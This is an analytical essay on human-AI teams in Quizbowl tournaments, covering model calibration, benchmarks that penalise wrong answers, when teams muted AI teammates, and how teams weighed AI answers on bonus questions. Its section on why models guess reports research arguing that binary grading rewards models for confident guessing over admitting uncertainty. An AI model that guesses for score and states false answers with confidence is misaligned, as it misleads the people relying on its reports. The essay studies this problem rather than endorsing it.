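Researchers can also ask a model how sure it is. Sung and colleagues prompted each model to give an answer followed by a probability between 0 and 1. They compared this stated confidence, often called verbalised confidence, with the average token probability in the answer. Their measures included expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A value of 0.22 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 22 percentage points on average.

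| Calibration error (lower is better) | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.224 |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.259 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.339 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.829 | 0.570 |

Stated confidence was more accurate than token probabilities for both GPT models and for Llama 2, an older model from Meta, but less accurate for the other three. Even GPT-4o's stated confidence was off by 22 points. The live matches used token probabilities, so the GPT models buzzed based on the less well-calibrated signal. They might have done better with their stated confidence, but the researchers did not try this in a match.

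Token probabilities are also limited because they apply to a particular wording. A model might split its probability between "Van Gogh self-portraits" and "self-portraits of Vincent van Gogh", so that neither reaches 97% even though both are correct. Sung and colleagues consider the probabilities reliable because the answers are only three or four words long. Still, this split may explain some of the cases where a model had the right answer but did not buzz.

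### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training causes some false answers and that the usual tests then discourage models from answering "I don't know". The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

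The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model that assigns high probability to true statements and low probability to false ones can also serve as a test of which statements are valid. If no method can tell the valid statements from the false ones, no model can reliably produce only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors:

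share of outputs that are errors ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − corrections.

The corrections are small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated in a limited sense. Birthdays illustrate the result. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 others. It will misjudge about half the statements in the test, so nearly all the dates it produces will be wrong. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others are missing altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays.

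A model could avoid all these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then imitate the training text badly. Later stages of training could teach it to say this only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think this has not happened because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who train for high scores will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

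Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2) and 9 points at 90%. Quizbowl's penalty for wrong interruptions already works this way, with a threshold of one-third. Years of playing under such a penalty may help explain why the human teams buzzed more sensibly than the models.

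The bound on pretrained models is a mathematical result, whereas the claim about grading rests on the incentive and the survey of benchmarks. Without a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules, we don't know how much guessing a change in grading would remove. Some evidence suggests that later training can harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred outputs, and less closely afterwards.

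### Do newer models admit what they don't know?

The GPT models in the live matches date from 2023 and 2024. For newer models, the most useful evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software, which an AI system generated from academic and industry sources. A model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 if it declines to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The total runs from −100 to 100. Under this rule, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

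The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%), not 81%. The table converts published results for four models into shares of all questions.

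| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score | Right when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 93% |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, which leaves out the earlier version's questions that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

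Only three models scored above zero at launch, led by Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it knew more answers, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-5.5 also improved on GPT-5 by knowing more. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5, according to Artificial Analysis' figures for April 2026.

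Gemini 4 Carbon had fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but less than a quarter as many wrong ones, because it declined or gave only a partial answer on more than a third of the questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%. So at least some current models can hold back when they would otherwise be wrong. But a low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model could reach 0% by refusing every question. The lowest rate in September 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

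A new model may decline to answer less often than the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources. Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. In July 2026 Anthropic had also reported a surprising number of cases in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

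Accuracy alone does not show how well a player or a model can tell when it is right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified. Google adapted this set of short factual questions from an OpenAI test. The score does not show how many of the other responses were wrong answers and how many were refusals.

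AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers but not its stated confidence. A model that answers only when it is more than 50% sure could still report 99% confidence every time. The benchmark also has no human players and does not use Quizbowl questions, so it cannot show whether people still judge their own knowledge better than the newest models do.

Even so, how readily a machine declines to answer matters to a teammate. Suppose the machine's answer differs from the player's, and the averages in the table hold for that question. The player should keep their own answer against Claude Fable 5.1 if they are more than 76% sure of it, but against Gemini 4 Carbon only if they are more than 93% sure. However, Carbon gives no full answer on more than a third of the questions, and on some of those its best guess might have been right.

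## Deciding in advance whether to let the machine answer: muting in the 2025 tournaments

A player who sees a machine's doubtful answer can reject it. But on a tossup, the answer counts as soon as the machine buzzes, so its human teammates have to decide beforehand whether to let it play. Gor and colleagues studied this decision in two tournaments, one in person at the University of Maryland on June 14, 2025, and the other online a week later.

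### Players and machines

Twenty-three people played in nine teams. They averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. Each team had up to three people and two AI teammates. There were 24 games of 20 tossups each, and every game had a theme, such as music, spatial reasoning or military history. The organisers planned about 45 minutes for each round, according to QANTA's page for players, *2025 human teams* (2025). That is longer than usual because both people and machines had to respond to each bonus.

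The invitation, *June 14 Human-AI Trivia Competition at the University of Maryland* (Boyd-Graber Ying, 2025), gave players reason to be suspicious of the machines from the start. The organisers said that the questions were "specially designed to stump computers" and told players not to choose computers that "neg", Quizbowl slang for interrupting with a wrong answer. People who had not read this warning might have muted their AI teammates less often.

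The members of the six prize-winning teams, listed in QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, also appear to include a co-author of the study and two of its question writers. Another question writer, Jaimie Carlson, built BlackRaven, the AI system that won first prize.

The AI teammates came from a four-week open competition. Entrants submitted about 60 programs for tossups and 25 for bonuses, and the organisers tested them on 80 questions of each type not used in the tournaments. They then paired each entrant's best tossup program with their best bonus program and chose the top eight pairs. Gor and colleagues count 16 AI systems, but their appendix describes only eight. Their analysis of the draft covers eight in each tournament, so the total of 16 may count some systems twice. QANTA (2025) set a later submission deadline for the online tournament, which would have allowed entrants to update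 their systems.

After each word of a tossup, the program gave its best guess and decided whether to buzz. The simplest programs sent a single prompt to one model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. A more complex program used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse the clues, GPT-4o to propose an answer and a Cohere model to assign the confidence. Another got answers from two models and reported zero confidence unless the answers matched exactly. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the error rates below describe programs from mid-2025.

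An AI teammate's buzzing on tossups could be a poor guide to its bonus answers, because separate programs handled the two kinds of question and sometimes used different models. One system used GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models for tossups, but DeepSeek V3 for bonuses.

### Choosing teammates

The players knew the AI systems only by nicknames such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", and at first had no information about how good each system was. Teams learned by watching which systems buzzed and whether their answers were right. Whenever a team won a tossup, it also saw its own AI teammates' bonus answers.

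In the in-person tournament, teams chose their AI teammates before each round in a "serpentine" draft. The lowest-scoring team picked first and the highest-scoring team last, then the order reversed for the second pick. This gave the weakest team its choice of all the systems and partly made up for differences in human skill. In the online tournament and in both tournaments' playoffs, the two opposing teams drafted before each game instead, so that the same AI could not play on both sides. Under QANTA's *Human Rules* for the 2026 tournaments, the team with the worst record chooses both of its computer players first.

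Gor and colleagues converted the teams' picks into a rating for each AI system and compared the ratings with the systems' actual performance. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Correlation of draft rating with | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Points on tossups | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Share of buzzes that were right | 0.79 | 0.67 |
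| Points on bonuses | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The teams had therefore worked out roughly which systems were better. The evidence is stronger for the in-person tournament, where Gor and colleagues report more informal discussion of the AI systems. With only eight systems in each ranking, a correlation below about 0.7 is not statistically significant by the usual test, and none of the online figures in the table reaches that level. The correlation with tossup points could also be too high if those points came from live play. Teams that distrusted a system would have picked it late and then muted it, which would have kept it from scoring.

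### How muting worked

A team could mute an AI teammate at the start of a game or between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. When one tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an AI buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

The clue fitted many works, and a careful player would have waited for the next clue, although a single mistake at 90% confidence does not prove that a machine is badly calibrated.

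The organisers' results page describes similar mistakes. One question about Clara Schumann described rhythms and themes from several of her works. AI systems confidently answered "Franz Liszt" and "Frédéric Chopin", while people often waited. Another question's answer was the apple in René Magritte's paintings. People often answered it correctly midway through, while several AI systems gave wrong answers such as "skull".

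Overall, 29.4% of AI buzzes and 20.0% of human buzzes were wrong. Gor and colleagues describe the people as better calibrated, although error rates alone are not enough to show that. Only 17.9% of tossups were answered by a person before any AI had buzzed, so much of a team's tossup score depended on whether it let its AI teammates play.

### What led teams to mute

An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team would mute it. The muting rate also varied by theme, from 30% to 100%. Teams muted up to 30% more on hard topics such as music and spatial reasoning. In QANTA's analysis, the question sets on those two topics were among the three that misled machines most. Teams tended to let the machines answer on literature and military history.

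These figures do not separate the effect of topic from the effect of recent mistakes. Each game had one theme, so a team that muted an AI during the music round may have done so because it expected the AI to be bad at music or because it had just seen the AI make two mistakes.

Recent accuracy was also a noisy measure of an AI's skill. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 tossup responses in 24 games, or about 16 per game. Even if people had never buzzed, the four AI teammates in a game would have averaged only about four buzzes each. If its errors are independent, an AI that is wrong on 29.4% of its buzzes has about a one-in-three chance of making at least two mistakes in four buzzes. For an AI that is wrong on 20%, as the human players were, the chance is 18%. A team that muted any AI with at least two mistakes in four buzzes would therefore mute quite a few good ones.

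### Why silencing a useful machine can pay

If every wrong buzz loses 5 points, the average AI buzz earned 10 × 0.706 − 5 × 0.294, or about 5.6 points, and the average human buzz earned 10 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2, or 7.0 points. On average, then, an AI buzz was much better for a team than no buzz. But only one member of a team can answer a tossup, so an AI that buzzes early prevents its human teammates from answering later.

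The effect of muting on a question depends on what a teammate would have done. The table leaves out the opponents and assumes that the teammate either answers correctly or stays silent. The last column adds 24 points for winning the bonus, since teams answered about 81% of bonus parts correctly.

| AI's buzz | Teammate, if the AI is muted | Effect of muting on tossup points | Effect including the bonus |
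|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Answers correctly | +15 | +39 |
| Wrong | Stays silent | +5 | +5 |
| Right | Answers correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Stays silent | −10 | −34 |

Whether muting the AI raises a team's score on average depends on how often teammates would buzz in its place. If a human buzz is worth 7.0 points, an AI buzz 5.6 and silence nothing, people must buzz on at least 80% of the tossups the AI would have taken (5.6 ÷ 7.0) for muting to help. An AI that is wrong on half its buzzes earns only 2.5 points per buzz, so muting it helps if people would buzz on at least 36% of those tossups. If the AI is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, muting it helps even if nobody else would answer.

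Several assumptions could change these figures:

- **The questions are comparable.** The human error rate comes from questions on which people chose to buzz, often after easier clues. They might do worse on the questions that the AI would have answered.
- **The AI error rate is typical.** Teams had already muted some of the worst AI teammates, whose later mistakes are therefore missing from the 29.4%.
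- **Every error costs 5 points.** Wrong answers at the end of a question cost nothing, so the averages for both people and machines are slightly too low.
- **Opponents do not matter.** In a real game, opponents may buzz while the human players are waiting for another clue.
- **Bonuses do not matter.** Adding 24 points for each correct tossup raises the required share of human buzzes from 80% to about 86%.

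### How much teams gained

To estimate the benefit of muting, Gor and colleagues compared each team's tossup points with what it would have scored if its AI teammates had stayed active. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting. The ninth, a strong human team, muted too readily and lost points its AI teammates would have earned.

The researchers also calculated the most points a team could have gained by muting at the best moment, if it had known the questions and the AI's actions in advance. The eight teams captured 79% of this maximum, which seems impressive given how few buzzes they had seen. But Gor and colleagues do not report how teams would have done by muting both AI teammates at the start of every game. If that policy had also captured most of the maximum, the 79% would be weak evidence of the teams' good judgment.

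An invented game shows how perfect foresight works. An AI teammate would buzz on five of the 20 tossups.

| Tossup | AI's buzz | What a teammate would do | Value of leaving the AI active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | Stay silent | +10 |
| 7 | Wrong | Answer correctly | −15 |
| 12 | Right | Stay silent | +10 |
| 15 | Wrong | Answer correctly | −15 |
| 18 | Wrong | Stay silent | −5 |

The best policy keeps the AI active through tossup 3 and mutes it before tossup 7, which gains 25 points over never muting. Muting at the start gains 15. A team that mutes right after the first mistake gains only 10. That is a sensible response to the evidence, but it is late by this standard because the team could not foresee the mistake.

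There is more than one best moment to mute. Muting right after tossup 3 gains exactly as much as muting right before tossup 7. A researcher who labels one of these moments "optimal" will count a team that chose another as early or late, even though the team lost nothing.

### The timing figures

Gor and colleagues report that teams muted at the best time in 9% of cases, too late in 73% and too early in 18%. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average. The researchers also report that mutings overall came 3.4 questions too soon on average, and suggest that teams gave up on their AI teammates prematurely after a few early mistakes.

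These figures cannot all be right. The early mutings add 0.18 × 9.8, or about 1.8 questions, to the overall average. Mutings at the best time add nothing, and late ones reduce the average. If each late muting was late by just one question, the overall average would be about 1.0 question early, and any longer delay would reduce it further, so the average cannot be 3.4 questions early.

One possible explanation is that the average was actually 3.4 questions late. The late mutings would then have come about 7.1 questions after the best moment, which fits the researchers' statement that late mutings were more common but missed by less than early ones. Another is that the researchers swapped the labels "early" and "late" in the percentages. In that case, 73% of mutings came about 7.1 questions early, 18% came 9.8 questions late, and the average was indeed 3.4 questions early. People usually muted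 too late under the first explanation and too early under the second.

Gor and colleagues gave the same figures in their May 2026 preprint and did not correct them in the version published that July. Late muting seems more plausible, because teams that respond to mistakes will usually act after the best moment. The claim that teams abandoned their AI teammates too soon rests on the impossible average and should be set aside until someone recalculates that average from the tournament data, which the researchers have released. Either way, teams rarely muted at the moment the researchers consider best.

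Gor and colleagues count about 150 muting decisions, but with four AI teammates in each of 24 games, there were only 96 opportunities to mute an AI for the rest of a game. They also write that muting required an action before each tossup, which conflicts with their description of it as lasting until the end of the game. Perhaps teams could reverse a muting, or some mutings were counted more than once. If teams could reverse it, the best policy would be to mute the AI only on the questions it would get wrong, which would gain 35 points in the invented game instead of 25.

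### What the estimate leaves out

The estimated gain from muting depends on what would have happened if muted AIs had been active and active AIs had been muted. When an AI was muted, the researchers could work out when it would have buzzed and what it would have answered, and they had a record of what the human players did. When an active AI buzzed wrongly, its team lost the right to answer, so nobody could observe whether a human teammate would have known the answer later. Gor and colleagues point out that removing the wrong buzz helps the team in either case, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is 5 points if the teammate would have stayed silent and 15 if the teammate would have been right.

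Human players may also behave differently when an AI teammate is active. A player who expects the AI to buzz early might rush to answer first, or might leave the question to the AI. Replaying the same human buzzes with the AI switched on or off misses both effects.

The researchers counted only tossup points, not the bonuses that follow, which probably makes muting look better than it was. Without bonuses, muting an AI that would have been wrong can gain 15 points, and muting one that would have been right can lose 10. With an average bonus included, the gain rises to 39 and the loss to 34, so the gain is no longer much larger than the loss. Some teams that gained tossup points by muting may have gained little overall, or even lost points.

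### Control by topic

Gor and colleagues recommend letting people choose the topics or difficulty levels on which an AI may act, instead of giving them a single on/off switch. They argue that the machines' accuracy varied widely by subject and that teams already took this into account when muting.

Muting an AI only on its weak subjects can earn more points than always muting it or always leaving it active. Suppose an AI is wrong on 15% of its literature buzzes and 50% of its music buzzes. Its buzzes then earn an average of 7.75 points on literature and 2.5 on music, while its human teammates average 5 points on either subject when it is muted. With equal numbers of questions on each subject, the team earns about 5.1 points per question if the AI is always active, 5.0 if it is always muted, and about 6.4 if it is muted only on music.

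The tournaments did not test such a control. Because each game had a single theme, the ordinary mute button worked much like a switch for that topic. In a standard Quizbowl game, subjects change from one tossup to the next, so the AI system would have to recognise the subject from the opening clue before applying the team's choice.

Finer control also requires more evidence. A team that sees an AI buzz four times in a game has little basis for judging it overall, and even less for judging it on music, literature and science separately. Gor and colleagues suggest showing people a running record of the AI's successes and failures in each subject, which would let teams pool evidence from several games. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026*, an announcement from a research institute on trustworthy AI, says that clues in the June 2026 tournaments could include photographs, maps and diagrams. Image questions would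 need a separate record, because an AI's results on written clues may be a poor guide to how well it interprets images.

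## Deciding whether to take an answer the machine has given: bonus questions in the 2025 tournaments

A team that mutes an AI teammate has to predict the AI's mistakes. On a bonus question, the team can read the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The players then need to judge that answer, and they often have a different answer of their own and a second machine's answer to compare it with.

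### From first guess to final answer

For each part of a bonus, the moderator read the question, and the human players conferred and gave one answer as a team. They then saw the answers of their two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. Finally, the humans gave the answer that counted, which could be their first answer, either machine's answer, or a new one.

The team's first guess didn't count toward its score, and nobody told the team whether it was right. Gor and colleagues recorded it to compare each team's answers before and after seeing the machines' suggestions. They attribute the changes to the AI, although a second discussion would sometimes change an answer even without new information. No team was asked to reconsider without seeing the suggestions, so the size of that effect is unknown.

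In one part, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine on the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen. The human players guessed nitrogen. An AI called RodeRunner used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another AI, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen and earned 10 points, which it would have missed by following the more confident machine.

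The first guesses probably understate what the players could have scored alone. A team that knew it would get help had little reason to work hard on a guess that earned nothing. Some teams gave no answer, and a team's guess also counted as wrong if one player knew the answer but the others chose a different one.

### Where the correct answers came from

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| The team's first guess | 42.8% |
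| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers on each question | 77.6% |
| At least one of the three answers above | 81.2% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

Exactly one machine was right on 36.4% of questions, and both were right on 41.2%. A team that always picked the right machine would therefore gain 18.2 percentage points over one that picked at random. By comparison, questions that only the humans had answered correctly added 3.6 points.

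When teams did not know the answer but one of the machines answered correctly, they picked the right machine 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Much of this is probably because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. For example, a player who cannot name a painter may still know that one of two suggested painters lived in the wrong century.

Teams also gained a lot by accepting an AI's answer when they were unsure. In 50.7% of cases, they had no first answer or were not confident in it. They then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and that answer was right in 73.4% of these cases. Correct answers that unsure teams took from an AI made up about 36% of all final answers (0.507 × 0.963 × 0.734). Most of the 39-point improvement from first guess to final answer required only that teams notice when they didn't know.

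The final answers were right slightly more often than the three earlier answers combined. Gor and colleagues report that teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor the machines had been right. Sometimes an AI's explanation contained the correct answer even though the AI gave a different one, and further discussion could also produce a new idea.

Grading may have contributed too. A program called PEDANTS marked the machines' answers, while human judges checked correctness more generally. If the program rejected a correct AI answer because of its wording, and a judge then accepted the same answer from the team, the team would seem to have found a correct answer that neither machine gave.

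### Did the teams beat the best machine?

Gor and colleagues conclude that the teams achieved synergy, meaning people and machines together did better than either alone. This holds for the machines each team actually had. Picking the right one of a team's two AI teammates every time would have scored 77.6%, the most a team could have scored by relying on them alone. The teams' final answers scored 4.1 points higher.

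The result is less impressive when compared with the top AI system in the competition, which was right on about 80% of the researchers' questions. A player who copied all its answers might have come within two points of the average team. This comparison is inexact because Gor and colleagues do not report that system's accuracy on the bonuses that teams faced. Most teams also couldn't use that system because of the draft.

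Another useful comparison would be a machine-only team that gives the shared answer when its two AI systems agree and otherwise follows the system with the better record. Without that team's score, we don't know how much of the human and AI teams' success came from human judgment and how much from having two machines to compare.

Earlier research gave reason to expect a worse result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores.

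| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, on tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

People usually did better with a machine's help, but those who worked with a stronger machine usually did worse than the machine alone. (The figure for creating content is not statistically distinguishable from zero.) Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which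 is less than they would have scored by copying it. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the machine is wrong.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a more recent, automated update from the same research programme, found a similar pattern. Combining people and AI improved on people alone by a g of 0.53, based on 1,955 results. Only 171 of these results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the combination fell short of the better of the two, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so a negative average does not rule out gains in a particular setting.

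The tournaments belong to the least promising category, since the machines did better alone than the people did and people had the final say. Several features may explain why the teams gained anyway. The teams had two advisers, while most experiments provide one. The players were experienced, and they could check an answer against the clues, whereas a reader of a hotel review has little to check it against. Bonus questions also have no fixed list of options, so an adviser can suggest an answer that a stuck player had not thought of.

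### How often teams made each mistake

Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9% (39 of 998 cases) and an over-reliance rate of 1.7% (11 of 666). The 50 mistakes come to about two per game, so the two teams together lost about 20 points a game. These figures are from the preprint. In the conference version, the rates are 3.7% and 1.5%, and the 64.5% reported below is 60.7%.

The denominators of 666 and 998 are too large, even if every guess qualified. If first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, 1,440 decisions would include about 616 right guesses and 824 wrong ones. The total of 1,440 is also doubtful, because it equals 24 games × 20 bonuses × 3 parts, as if every tossup had led to a bonus. If only the winning team answered each bonus, the 387 recorded tossup responses could have led to at most 1,161 bonus parts.

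The denominators also seem to include cases where the mistake was impossible, since a team can over-rely only if at least one machine is wrong. The two machines agreed with each other in 421 of the 666 cases, and there were only 62 cases in which neither supported the team's correct answer. So both machines agreed with a team that was already right in at least 359 cases (421 − 62). Without those cases, the rate is 11 mistakes in 245 to 307 cases, or about 4%.

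The true under-reliance rate is probably also higher than 3.9%. Gor and colleagues say elsewhere that people adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which suggests that they failed to adopt one 5.6% of the time. Both rates would still be far below those in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study, which were about 28% for over-reliance and 70% for under-reliance.

The next table breaks down the mistakes by the team's confidence, which one researcher judged from recordings, and by whether a machine supported the first guess. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

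| Situation | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Team confident | 30 of 178 (16.9%) | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |
| Team unsure | 9 of 820 (1.1%) | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| A machine supported the first guess | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 3 of 604 (0.5%) |
| No machine supported the first guess | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |

If these counts cover all first guesses, confident teams were right 78% of the time (632 of 810) and unsure teams only 4% of the time (34 of 854). Blank answers partly explain the low figure for unsure teams, but the teams still had a good sense of when they knew something. It was therefore sensible for them to keep confident answers and give up doubtful ones. However, confident teams that were wrong often refused correct help, making 30 of the 39 under-reliance mistakes.

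The bottom right cell most closely matches an ordinary experiment with one adviser, since the team was right and nothing on the screen supported its answer. Teams gave up their answer in 12.9% of these cases, less than half the rate in the hotel-review study, although the tasks are very different.

### When a machine supports a wrong answer

About half of the under-reliance mistakes (20 of 39) happened when one machine gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases, and in 17 of the 21 where they were confident. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

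The 64.5% alone does not show that. A team in this position sees two votes for its answer and one against, and can't tell that the majority is wrong. Whether it should stick with its answer depends on how often such majorities are right. The researchers' table implies that in between 183 and 245 cases the team was right, one machine agreed, and the other did not. So when only one machine agreed with the team, the team's answer was right at least about six times as often as the other machine's.

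Keeping the answer was therefore a good policy, and teams did better than if they had always followed it. They gave up the wrong answer in 11 of the 31 cases, and at most three times gave up a right answer that a machine supported. This looks more like good judgment than bias. Showing bias would require evidence that teams gave the agreeing machine more weight than its record justified.

The machine's agreement with a player did deserve less weight than a fully independent opinion would. People and machines often fail on the same questions, so a machine that agrees with a player may have been misled by the same clue. Radiologists seem to overlook this problem. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists treated an AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own judgment. The radiologists also gave the prediction too little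 weight overall, and their average performance did not improve.

### Do people trust themselves too little?

Boyd-Graber drew a different lesson from the tournaments. He told Carroll that people believe in themselves less than they should, and that the worst case was a team that gave up the right answer for the machine's wrong one. The researchers counted 11 such cases, and 39 in which a team kept its own wrong answer. Teams had more chances to make the second mistake because their first guesses were usually wrong. But even after correcting for this, under-reliance on the machine was at least as common as over-reliance, at about 5.6% against 4%.

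His remark fits unsure teams better. They gave up 3 of their 34 right answers, all among the six cases where no machine supported them. Six cases are too few for a general claim about self-belief. Confident teams made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer, much more often.

The over-reliance rate may also miss some of the losses he had in mind. QANTA's results page describes a question about the distances between capital cities. The answer was Luxembourg City, but the machines suggested Bonn and Brussels, and teams that had discussed Luxembourg moved towards the machines' answers. If a player had suggested Luxembourg but the team's first guess was something else, the loss would not count as over-reliance.

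QANTA's other example is less convincing. The answer to a question about Pieter Bruegel's painting *The Peasant Wedding* was "bowls". Teams were considering "pies", and the machines suggested "pies" and "loaves of bread". These teams were already wrong, so the machines failed to help them but did not lead them away from a correct answer.

Gor and colleagues also found differences between teams. Team 8, a strong team, tended to rely on the machine too little, and Team 4, a weak one, too much. Teams of middling strength had the best balance. Advice to trust oneself more would therefore have been wrong for Team 8. However, the nine teams averaged only five or six of the 50 mistakes each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

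### What teams based their choices on

The researcher who watched the recordings also noted the reason for each choice. The analysis covers 682 cases where a team revised its answer, had a real choice to make, and could have chosen at least one correct answer. (This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary of the data, which lists only about 450 changed answers.)

| Reason for the choice | Cases | Final answer right |
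|---|---|---|
| The two machines agreed | 375 | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| A machine's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| A machine's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| A machine's confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

Players based a machine's reputation on its answers to earlier questions, and one advised teammates to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". The players' own knowledge was a much better guide than reputation, and teams used it in three-quarters of the cases where they could not rely on agreement. In most of these cases they had not come up with the right answer themselves, but they knew enough to judge the machines' suggestions.

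### How far to trust two machines that agree

The 100% in the table's first row partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases. They included only cases where a correct answer was available, which leaves out those where the team was wrong and both machines gave the same wrong answer, so following them would have been a mistake. The only failure the sample could include is a team giving up a right answer for a wrong one that the machines shared, and this never happened in the cases analysed.

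Gor and colleagues also write that over-reliance rose above 10% when the machines agreed on a wrong answer, but their table shows no over-reliance in the 421 cases where the machines agreed. The figure above 10% is the 12.9% for teams that no machine supported, and the machines disagreed with each other in all eight cases of over-reliance in that group.

How far a team should trust agreement between the machines depends on how often agreed answers are right. The published counts give a rough estimate. The machines agreed in 838 cases, and at least 737 of the shared answers were right: 375 that teams adopted, 3 that teams refused, and 359 that matched a correct first guess. That is at least 88%, and the counts are consistent with as much as 95%. The accuracy figures give a lower estimate of about 82%, since both machines were right on 41.2% of questions and agreed in about 50% of cases. Agreement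 was a strong signal, but by these estimates about 5% to 18% of agreed answers were wrong.

The value of agreement depends on whether machines make the same mistakes. In an invented set of 100 questions, two machines are each right on 60. Both are right on 40, exactly one is right on another 40, and both are wrong on the other 20.

- If they give the same wrong answer on 2 of the last 20 questions, they agree on 42 questions in total, and an agreed answer is right 95% of the time.
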